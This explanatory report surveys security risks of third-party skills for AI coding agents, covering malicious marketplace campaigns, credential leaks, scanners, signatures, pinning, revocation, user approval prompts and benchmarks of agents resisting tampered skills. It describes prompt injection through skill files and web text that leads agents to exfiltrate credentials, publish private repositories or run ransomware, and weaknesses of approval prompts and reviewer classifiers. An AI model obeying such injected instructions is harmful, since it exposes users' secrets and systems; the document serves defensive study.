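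The researchers then ran each candidate skill in Claude Code, inside an isolated environment containing fake credentials. The credentials carried a marker unique to the skill, so any leak could be traced. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times on material containing injected instructions. Three researchers then independently and manually reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in two of the ordinary runs or one of the runs with injected instructions.

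In 907 skills, sending credentials was judged harmless because the skill had declared it and needed to do it. Another 437 skills leaked credentials through carelessness, and 83 were malicious. Together, these 520 careless or malicious skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 problems.

The accidental leaks account for 1,371 of the problems, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) involve a script that exposes a secret in its output. Typically, a developer prints an access token while testing and forgets to remove the line. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but an agent framework adds the script's output to the context, where the token is available to every later step. Text injected from a web page could then induce the model to reveal it. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked under attack but not reliably in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues also write that 466 of the 520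 skills leak "during normal execution", which must include at least 183 of those 237. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes similar accidents in MCP servers, where logs and caches keep private data on the disk after a tool has finished.

One malicious skill advertised weather forecasts but sent the user's credential file to an attacker. Researchers found that 55 of the 83 malicious skills contained code that let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. One would expect this if the ability to run code also gives access to files and the network.

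Chen and colleagues trace the exposure to ambient authority. A careless weather skill that prints the user's email password and a malicious one that sends it elsewhere can both read the password because the agent's process can. If the framework gave the skill access only to the forecast service, neither leak could happen, and nobody would have to judge the developer's intentions. Restricting access wouldn't prevent every accidental leak, though. In 107 skills, the developer had written credentials into the skill's own files, where anyone who downloads the skill can find them.

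The true rate on SkillsMP may be higher than 3.1%, because the keyword search excluded nearly half the sample from further testing and a malicious script can stay dormant for longer than the test environment's two-minute limit. Rates on other marketplaces may differ.

### The case for broad access

Least privilege would prevent much of this harm, but an agent's needs change from one task to the next. In a known attack on GitHub users, text planted in a public repository led an agent to publish the user's private repositories. A token that could only read the one repository in the GitHub example would have stopped this attack. But in Parkinson and colleagues' continuation of that example, the user's next task is to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

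The same problem arises within a single skill. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that an action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Emailing the text of a contract to a colleague is useful if the user asked for it but a breach of confidence otherwise, even though the skill, the file and the email tool may be the same in both cases.

Pirch and colleagues found that the security-focused alternatives to OpenClaw typically have fewer features and less flexibility in exchange for stronger isolation. They also describe an agent's usefulness as closely tied to the breadth of its features.

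Download figures suggest that demand is moving towards broader access. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads of 3,854 servers. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. A download doesn't prove that an agent called the tool, but people seem to want agents that can act in situations tool authors didn't plan for.

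Agents hold some of their access for convenience rather than need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers are tempted to load a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because flexible execution is valuable. Models can also choose badly among the tools they have. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

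A general-purpose agent doesn't have to list the access it needs in advance. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could set up an employee's access afresh for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the work. The agent can't misuse a credential that the software never supplies, however capable the model is. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the division of a job into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.

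Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which an agent starts with little access and receives more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Each temporary grant uses part of a budget, and the amount used rises with the power of the access and with repeated requests. They haven't yet tested how well this works.

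## Malicious components in marketplaces and the limits of checking before installation

A malicious component can't use the agent's access until somebody installs it, so the obvious defence is to catch it before then, either in the marketplace or on the user's side. Marketplaces for skills grew quickly, and by the end of January 2026 criminals were publishing on at least one of them. Their campaigns give a fair idea of what each kind of check can do, because a check that would have stopped one campaign would often have missed another.

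### ClawHavoc

ClawHavoc was a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and ClawHub did no automated scanning. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious software, dates the first 28 skills to January 27–29, 2026, and a second group of 386 to January 31–February 2. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software security nonprofit, attributes 1,184 skills from twelve accounts to the campaign.

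The malicious skills imitated tools that people search for. Koi's first count included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names were misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name. PDF tools and fake security scanners appeared later, so a user looking for a skill to extract text from contracts could have found a malicious one.

In the main campaign, a skill's documentation included instructions for the user to install another program first. That program stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. Limits on the agent did not protect users who installed the program themselves.

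The six malicious skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two of them performed the market searches they advertised, so someone who tried either one would have seen correct results, but they also gave an attacker control of the machine. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's stored access keys.

According to OWASP, five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware at the campaign's peak. But the ranking is weak evidence of the number of victims. Li and colleagues cite a report that attackers inflated download counts and ratings during ClawHavoc, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it.

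### The July 2026 campaign and its install counter

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a slower attack. On July 2, 2026, the attacker copied the public source code of an AI tool called Paperclip and published it under an organisation name close to the real one. On July 5, the copied skills, still harmless, appeared on skills.sh, a marketplace that the cloud company Vercel runs. The attacker added malicious instructions on July 11, the same day the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

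An agent that followed the new instructions ran a program that searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and access keys and sent the contents to the attacker. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Vercel and GitHub removed them on August 2, within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

By then the marketplace's counters showed over 1.7 million installations. It would be easy to take this for 1.7 million victims, but Zenity Labs warns that the counters don't measure unique users and that the number of victims is unknown. There are several reasons why the two can differ widely:

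- A person who installs six of the skills on two computers adds twelve to the total.
- The 1.7 million is a sum over a whole family of skills, many of which refer to one another and shared a repository.
- Anyone who installed a skill before July 11 received a clean version, though it may have changed later.
- An agent reached the malicious instructions only when it had to set up Paperclip, so a skill could sit on a machine without doing harm. Zenity Labs treats a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and other installations as exposures to investigate.

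Attackers can also inflate such counters. Li and colleagues cite the security company Mitiga, which observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and leaving positive reviews. It is unknown whether that happened in July. The counter is therefore at best a loose upper limit on the number of people who installed the skills from that marketplace, and it leaves out copies from elsewhere.

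Inflated installation counts are themselves harmful because people take a high count as a sign that others have tried a skill and found it safe, and a trending list shows the skill to more people. The July skills got their first installations as harmless copies of someone else's work, and the malicious versions kept the count.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have also built and tested malicious or deceptive skills themselves. These tests show what a skill can do with the access it gets, but they aren't evidence of what criminals have done.

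In December 2025, the research group Cato CTRL presented a skill advertised as a GIF converter. According to Li and colleagues, it returned harmless output to the agent while downloading and running working ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. A user who approved an image converter would have had no reason to expect it to download programs.

In a February 2026 test of data theft, Mitiga's researchers copied out a software project's complete source code within four user interactions. The audit log was empty afterwards, so a company that checked it to see whether a skill had taken anything might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

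In June 2026, the security company AIR distributed a fake skill through a popular marketplace as a test and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. It was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

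The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR itself, which sells security products, as Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. Hoppe traced the skill through the public record on GitHub and could confirm that it had passed a review and entered a popular collection. The file was still available there in late September, three months after AIR published its report.

### How common malicious skills are

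Published figures on dangerous skills run from 0.16% to more than a third, largely because researchers have counted different things.

The highest figures count vulnerabilities, not malicious skills. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, and an honest author can easily create one, for example by leaving an access key in a script. Li and colleagues cite an audit covering 42,447 skills, which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of those it analysed. Snyk (2026), a security company, found some security flaw in more than a third of the skills it audited and a critical one in about 13%.

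Honest skills can also depend on outside text. A survey that Li and colleagues cite found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) refer the agent to untrusted sources of instructions outside the package. Those skills have been installed 6.7 million times. Most of the outside pages may well be ordinary documentation, but whoever controls such a page can change what the agent reads.

To count malicious skills, researchers have to establish what each skill does and whether its author intended it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces in January 2026. They called a skill malicious if it did at least one of six things, such as stealing credentials, sending out private data or manipulating the agent, and the way it was built suggested intentional abuse rather than a bug.

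The researchers first searched the collection for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which flagged 4,287 skills. They ran these in isolated environments containing fake credentials, and 762 showed some suspicious behaviour. Two researchers then independently examined each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. One actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

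Liu and colleagues regard their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. They rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be attacks that their tests had missed. If the same rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, the tests missed about 80 attacks. They ran each skill they tested for at most a minute, so they could have missed code that waited longer to act, and they didn't test the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

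In a newer and larger count, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills for its review of the first half of 2026, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). Over that period, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. Some of the increase may reflect more skills or better detection.

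| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two marketplaces, January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories, first half of 2026 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Koi | over 10,700 on ClawHub, February 2026 | 824 | just under 8% |
| Bitdefender, reported by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | not given here | about 17% |

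Both high shares come from OpenClaw's early weeks, when a few accounts were uploading malicious skills in bulk to a small marketplace. The marketplaces that Liu and colleagues studied mainly index public code repositories, so they also include many skills that people wrote for their own use. The studies also require different levels of evidence before counting a skill as malicious. OWASP cites a figure from the project behind SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner, that 5.2% of skills show "likely malicious intent". That is over thirty times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed by watching skills run.

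These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing malware, because that also depends on how often each skill is downloaded. One malicious skill at the top of a popular list can reach more people than a thousand that few people download.

### OWASP's list of skill risks

OWASP circulated a draft of its list in June 2026 and released version 1.0 on August 17. The draft rated two risks as critical, four as high and four as medium. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* (2026), version 1.0 omits the ratings until a new scoring system is ready, and it numbers the risks along a skill's path from author to user, not by urgency. The fifth entry changed from unsafe loading of data files to instructions that a skill takes from elsewhere.

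| Risk in version 1.0 | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Malicious skills | The author intends harm |
| 2. Supply chain compromise | An attacker reaches users through a marketplace, a publisher's account or software the skill depends on |
| 3. Over-privileged skills | A skill has more access than its job requires |
| 4. Insecure metadata | A skill's name, publisher or declared permissions may be false, because its author writes them |
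| 5. Untrusted external instructions | The agent follows text from outside the package |
| 6. Weak isolation | The skill runs with the agent's full access |
| 7. Update drift | Fixes never reach an installed skill, or harmful updates reach it unchecked |
| 8. Poor scanning | Scanners built for code miss risks in prose |
| 9. No governance | An organisation doesn't know which skills it runs and can't withdraw them |
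| 10. Cross-platform reuse | Warnings and permission lists disappear when a skill moves to another product |

Adversa AI, a security company that contributed to version 1.0, doubts that malicious skills are the place to start. It catalogued nine publicly documented incidents with AI programming agents between June 2025 and July 2026, and none involved a malicious skill. The damage came from legitimate tools with too much authority and too little containment. Nine is a small sample, and credential theft is less likely to become public than a deleted database. Even so, the finding is a reason not to put all effort into marketplace checks, which would not have prevented any of the nine incidents.

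### Marketplace review

Suppose a reviewer reads the PDF skill's instructions and script, then tries it on a sample contract. If all goes well, the reviewer has learned that this version looks legitimate and handled that contract correctly. Such a review is useful because a reviewer would probably have questioned many of the ClawHavoc skills, which asked the user to install an unexplained program from an unfamiliar source. Twelve accounts publishing about a hundred skills each should also have attracted attention.

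The large marketplaces don't require such a review, and the number of skills makes one hard to organise. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the collection that Liu and colleagues studied would take about 16,400 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Koi concludes that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has over 2,000 skills. A company whose staff need thirty skills can review them more easily. OWASP recommends that companies keep an internal collection of approved skills and have people install only from there.

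Reviewers also lack a precise standard to check against. The PDF skill's description covers text extraction but doesn't specify whether the skill may download a file, install character-recognition software or save a copy of the document. Li and colleagues argue that determining whether instructions stay within their declared purpose would require a much more exact statement of that purpose than a description provides. Reviewers therefore have to guess, and careful reviewers could reasonably disagree.

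The July campaign showed that even better reviewing can't catch changes made after the review. Anyone who examined the skills between July 5 and July 10 would have found clean copies of legitimate work and been right to approve them. The skills were changed afterwards, and an approval generally carries over to changed content. During those days, a reviewer could have caught the campaign only by noticing that the publisher wasn't the organisation it resembled.

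Scrutiny after publication can help with this. The July attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. According to Zenity Labs, outsiders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The attacker's skills, which had much the same purpose, were malicious for three weeks before anyone had them removed. PyPI has had many years to attract people who watch new uploads for malware. Outsiders might also catch malicious skills sooner if they could easily follow every change in skill marketplaces.

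### Automated scanning

A scanner can check every skill and update, which people can't. Some scanners search for known patterns in code, some use a language model to judge the instructions, and some run the skill in a test environment and record its behaviour. A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing it was built to detect in the material it examined.

Checks before installation have to cover prose as well as code. Liu and colleagues found 632 problems in the 157 malicious skills they studied, and 532 of those problems (84.2%) were in the main instruction file. Only 8.5% were in executable code, which is what conventional security scanners read.

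A skill's written instructions are hard to judge because the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. An instruction to read stored passwords is normal in a password manager. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but turned out not to be malicious were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The PDF skill might also be flagged, since it runs a script and may download files from the internet.

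This example uses invented figures to show how misses and false alarms add up. A marketplace has 1,000 skills, of which 5% are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

The scan reduced the proportion of malicious skills from one in 20 to about one in 180 among those that passed. But five malicious skills are still available, and users who install one depend on a second defence, such as a sandbox. The marketplace also has to work out which of the flagged skills are malicious, because about half of them are not.

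This second problem gets worse as malicious skills get rarer. If only 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' collection, the same scanner applied to 100,000 skills would catch 144 of the 160 malicious ones but also flag nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in 36 would be malicious. Liu and colleagues had a similar result in their own study, where they eventually confirmed as malicious one of every 27 skills flagged in the first step.

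Real scanners may have false alarm rates far above 5%. Adversa AI measured rates between 9% and 62% on legitimate skills, which would mean flagging between about 86 and 589 of the 950 honest skills in the illustration. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would then reject many honest ones. Adversa AI expects developers to respond to false alarms by making the scanner's verdict advisory, then ignoring it, and finally removing the scanner. The company has a commercial interest in other kinds of defence, but this pattern will be familiar to programmers who have worked with an oversensitive alarm.

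The 90% is also generous, because a detection rate describes how a scanner did on past malware, and attackers can change their methods in response. Running several scanners helps less if they miss the same skills, as they tend to. Two scanners that each miss 10% of malicious skills would together miss 1% only if their misses were independent. Adversa AI built a malicious skill that all eight scanners it tested failed to catch, and AIR reported much the same result with its harmless skill.

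A green tick in a marketplace doesn't show whether the scanner skipped a file it couldn't open or stopped before the end. Adversa AI therefore recommends three outcomes, "pass", "fail" and "incomplete", with a record of what the scanner examined. OWASP also reports that some skills offered as security scanners were malicious, and advises against letting any scanner that is itself a skill make the final decision.

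### Publisher signatures

A publisher signs a skill by using a secret key to produce a short code, called a digital signature, from the skill's files. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If anyone changes even one character of the PDF skill's script after signing, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the files came from someone who held the secret key and that nobody has changed them since. OWASP recommends that marketplaces require signatures and that agents refuse unsigned skills.

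A signature doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed all 1,184 skills. The July attacker could have signed the Paperclip copies with a valid key in the look-alike organisation's name, and a user who didn't notice the different name would have seen the check succeed. An attacker who takes over a real publisher's account may also get the signing key.

Signatures are more useful when the key belongs to a verified identity. According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace currently ties publication to a verified identity. If marketplaces did, an attacker would need a new identity for each banned account, and investigators who found one malicious skill could quickly find the others from the same publisher. This would have hampered ClawHavoc, which used twelve accounts, and the single actor behind more than half of the malicious skills that Liu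 and colleagues confirmed.

An accountant with a useful skill can now publish it without proving anything or managing a secret key. Some casual authors would give up if they had to do both. A marketplace could let them publish unsigned skills with a warning, but users who see a warning on most skills will probably learn to click past it.

OWASP also wants marketplaces to keep transparency logs, which are public records of every publication, update and deletion. A log shows outsiders that something has changed, but not whether the change is good. On July 11, an entry showing new setup instructions in a whole family of popular skills might have prompted somebody to read them.

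### Version pinning

Pinning means fixing a component to one exact version. The strongest kind identifies that version by a hash, a fingerprint of the files that changes whenever they do. If a company reviews the PDF skill and pins it by hash, its agents will reject a later version until somebody approves the new hash. This ties the approval to the content the reviewer saw. Signatures alone don't do this, because a publisher can sign an update as easily as the original.

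Users who pinned the Paperclip copies between July 5 and July 10 would have kept the clean versions, but those who pinned them on July 12 would have kept the malicious one. The protection pinning gives therefore depends on how well the pinned version was checked beforehand. Pinning would not have protected users from ClawHavoc skills that were malicious from the first day.

A pin protects only what the fingerprint covers, so it does not cover any other software that the PDF skill's script installs. OWASP advises pinning all these dependencies and their own dependencies too. Most skills that depend on outside software leave at least one dependency unpinned, so users would have to do much of the pinning themselves.

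Instructions that a skill loads from a web page are harder to handle, because the page's owner can rewrite them at any time and the skill's pinned folder will still match its fingerprint. The remedies Adversa AI lists include copying the page into the package before review, or recording the page's own fingerprint and comparing it every time the agent loads the text. These work for documentation that seldom changes, but not for a skill meant to read something new each day, such as a weather report or a company's current price list.

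The software that enforces the pin can also fail. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw disclosed in September 2026 that could make four programming agents run different plugin code from the pinned version. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.

Pinning blocks repairs as well as harmful updates, so a user who never changes the pin keeps every flaw in the approved version. This is why OWASP's entry on update drift covers both missing updates and harmful ones. A company can have somebody review each update before changing the pin, but it has to pay for that review each time. An individual with twenty skills is unlikely to review every update.

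### Revocation

Marketplaces can remove a malicious skill once somebody identifies it, and this has worked fairly well. They removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, and removal by Vercel and GitHub took less than twelve hours in August. Removal prevents new installations from that source.

Removing a malicious skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. The agent reads those from the user's disk without checking whether the marketplace still lists them. Li and colleagues found nothing in the skill format that would extend a withdrawal to installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who installed the July skills remain at risk until they delete them by hand. Many of these users may never learn that they need to delete them.

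Zenity Labs warns that copies of the July instructions may remain in other repositories and on websites that aggregate listings. According to OWASP, some attackers published the same malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, which didn't share scan results. Removing a skill from one marketplace therefore didn't alert the other.

An agent could check its installed skills against a list of known malicious ones each time it starts. Koi offers a similar check through Clawdex, a skill that compares new and installed skills with the company's database. Matching by fingerprint would catch an exact copy of a withdrawn PDF skill but miss a copy with one changed word. Matching by name or publisher would catch more copies but would also flag legitimate skills that share a name. Whoever maintains the list can disable software on other people's computers, so users need a way to challenge mistaken entries.

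To revoke a skill, a company first has to know what it has installed. OWASP recommends an inventory that records each skill's name, version, fingerprint, installation date and latest scan result, and who installed it. When a warning arrives, an administrator can use the inventory to find the affected machines in minutes. Without one, the administrator has to search every computer or ask every employee, and a skill that someone installed before leaving the company may keep running with that person's logins.

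Deleting the skill may not end the attack, because changes it made to the agent's startup files can remain. Deletion also can't recover data the skill has already sent out. Zenity Labs therefore advises users to replace every password and access key the machine could reach unless they can rule out that the July malware ran. A developer may have to do this for dozens of accounts.

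## Relying on the user's approval or the model's judgement

Some malicious skills get past marketplace checks and can next be stopped when the agent is about to act. Many frameworks have the user approve actions one at a time. Others rely on a language model, either the one that runs the agent or another that reviews its proposed actions.

### From proposed action to remembered answer

Suppose a user wants the text of a contract, and the agent loads the PDF skill. In a framework with approval prompts, the following happens:

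1. The model outputs a tool call, in this case a command that runs the skill's extraction script on the contract.
2. The framework compares the call with its permission rules. Claude Code has rules that allow, ask or deny, and Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that they can cover tools, commands, file paths, web domains and MCP servers.
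3. If an "allow" rule matches, the framework runs the command at once. If a "deny" rule matches, it blocks the command. Under an "ask" rule, it pauses and shows the user a prompt.
4. The user accepts or refuses.
5. The framework may remember the answer and apply it to later calls without asking again.

When a user's approval is saved as a rule, it can allow much more than the action the agent asked about. If the rule covers every Python program rather than one script, the agent can do almost anything on the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an "allow" rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A quarter of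 interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

### What a prompt can show

For the PDF skill, the prompt can show a command that names the script and the contract. A user who recognises both will find the request reasonable, but is in effect approving the script based on its file name. The prompt would look the same if the script also copied the user's saved passwords.

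To judge a request, the user may also need to know what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and allows the agent to send files, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

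Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke restrictions that the agent's user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
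|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with more information approved fewer forbidden requests but took about twice as long. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain: after statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, although the session lasted about 20 minutes and reviewing was their only task.

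A statement of this kind also depends on what was recorded. Hossain and colleagues use software that tracks which files were used to produce which others. If it recorded only that the PDF script had run, it couldn't report what the script had read.

### How users answer

Phone users had the same difficulty before agents existed. A 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed at installation. Android showed that list once per app, whereas Anthropic estimates that a programmer working with an agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

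Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

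*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. The researchers recruited users of coding agents in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, duplicate, rushed or otherwise suspicious.

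The survey listed seven types of action and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 130 (64%) often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for using the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Among the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the 97 others (67%). This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

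Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code and approving actions are different jobs. A reviewer can study finished code and return to it later, but has to judge an action before it happens, often in the middle of other work. An action's effects may also never appear in the code. If a malicious skill steals a password while the agent correctly fixes a bug, a careful code review will find nothing wrong.

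Of the respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because experienced users watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary, as 57% of respondents reported doing. Interrupting works when an agent has misunderstood its task, but a script can send out a file before anyone has time to react.

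The survey relies on respondents' descriptions of their own habits, and its sample doesn't represent all developers. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They also didn't ask about "allow" rules, which remove some prompts before the user sees them.

According to Anthropic's data, users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% reported in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't accept everything. The comparison is imperfect, because a user may reject a plan for being poor rather than dangerous.

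In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with an automated check. Still, the refusal rate was much lower than people's descriptions of their own habits would suggest.

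### The agent's own refusals

The model that runs the agent might refuse dangerous actions that users miss. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 155 cases based on 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request was harmless in every case, but the researchers altered the skill's instructions or nearby files, such as helper scripts, saved notes and reference documents, to lead the agent into doing something unsafe. After each run, a program written for that case checked the resulting files and records for evidence of the unsafe action.

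| Agent | Model | Unsafe action carried out | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
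| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but also carried out the unsafe action in more than 40% of cases, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The framework can matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in half the cases when it ran in Codex but only a third in Claude Code, although MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally badly in both. Anyone who says a model is safe to use with third-party skills therefore needs to specify the framework.

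False examples, summaries and reference material misled the agents most often, in 58.7% of cases on average. The agents were more cautious about tampered programs and other changes to the software that ran the task, which worked in 19.2% of cases on average. Jin and colleagues tried two defences on a sample of 60 cases. A written security policy made Codex safer but reduced the number of tasks it completed. Automatic guardrails for Claude Code blocked several risky tool calls but did not lower the overall rate of successful attacks.

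Jin and colleagues designed the cases to be hard to spot and chose attacks that leave clear evidence, so these percentages aren't the odds that a real malicious skill will succeed.

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw with 16 attacks, five from malicious skills and 11 from people sending messages to the agent. All 16 worked when the agent ran on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the tests with other models, largely without adapting the attacks to them, nine worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5. The choice of model mattered, but less for attacks through skills. With GPT-5.5, nine of the 11 attacks by message failed, but only two of the five attacks through skills failed.

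The choice of model made almost no difference in IronClaw, a similar agent built with security as a priority. Seven attacks worked with Qwen and both Gemini models, though one needed rewording for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six of the seven worked with GPT-5.5. In the other, GPT-5.5 looked up another user's secret as instructed but returned it redacted. Pirch and colleagues attribute the models' general compliance with the attacks to the agents' standing instructions, which push a model to be helpful and to assume that its surroundings are safe.

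Newer models are much better at resisting injected text. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude results mean that older failure rates shouldn't be applied to current models. But the scenarios tested text an agent comes across while working, not skills the user has installed, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

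It can also be unclear what a model should refuse. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a set of safety tests, separates obviously malicious skills from those whose risky actions could look reasonable in a trusted setting. A model can refuse to collect passwords during a PDF task because the task has nothing to do with passwords. Uploading the extracted text to a company's document store is harder to judge, because the model may not know whether the store belongs to the user's company.

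### A second model as reviewer

A framework can also leave the decision to a separate model that doesn't do the task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little ability to inspect or control.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a reviewer of this kind. Since August 14, 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. Auto mode doesn't review tools that only read or search, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. Auto mode also suspends remembered rules broad enough to let any program run, because commands they cover would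 otherwise skip the classifier.

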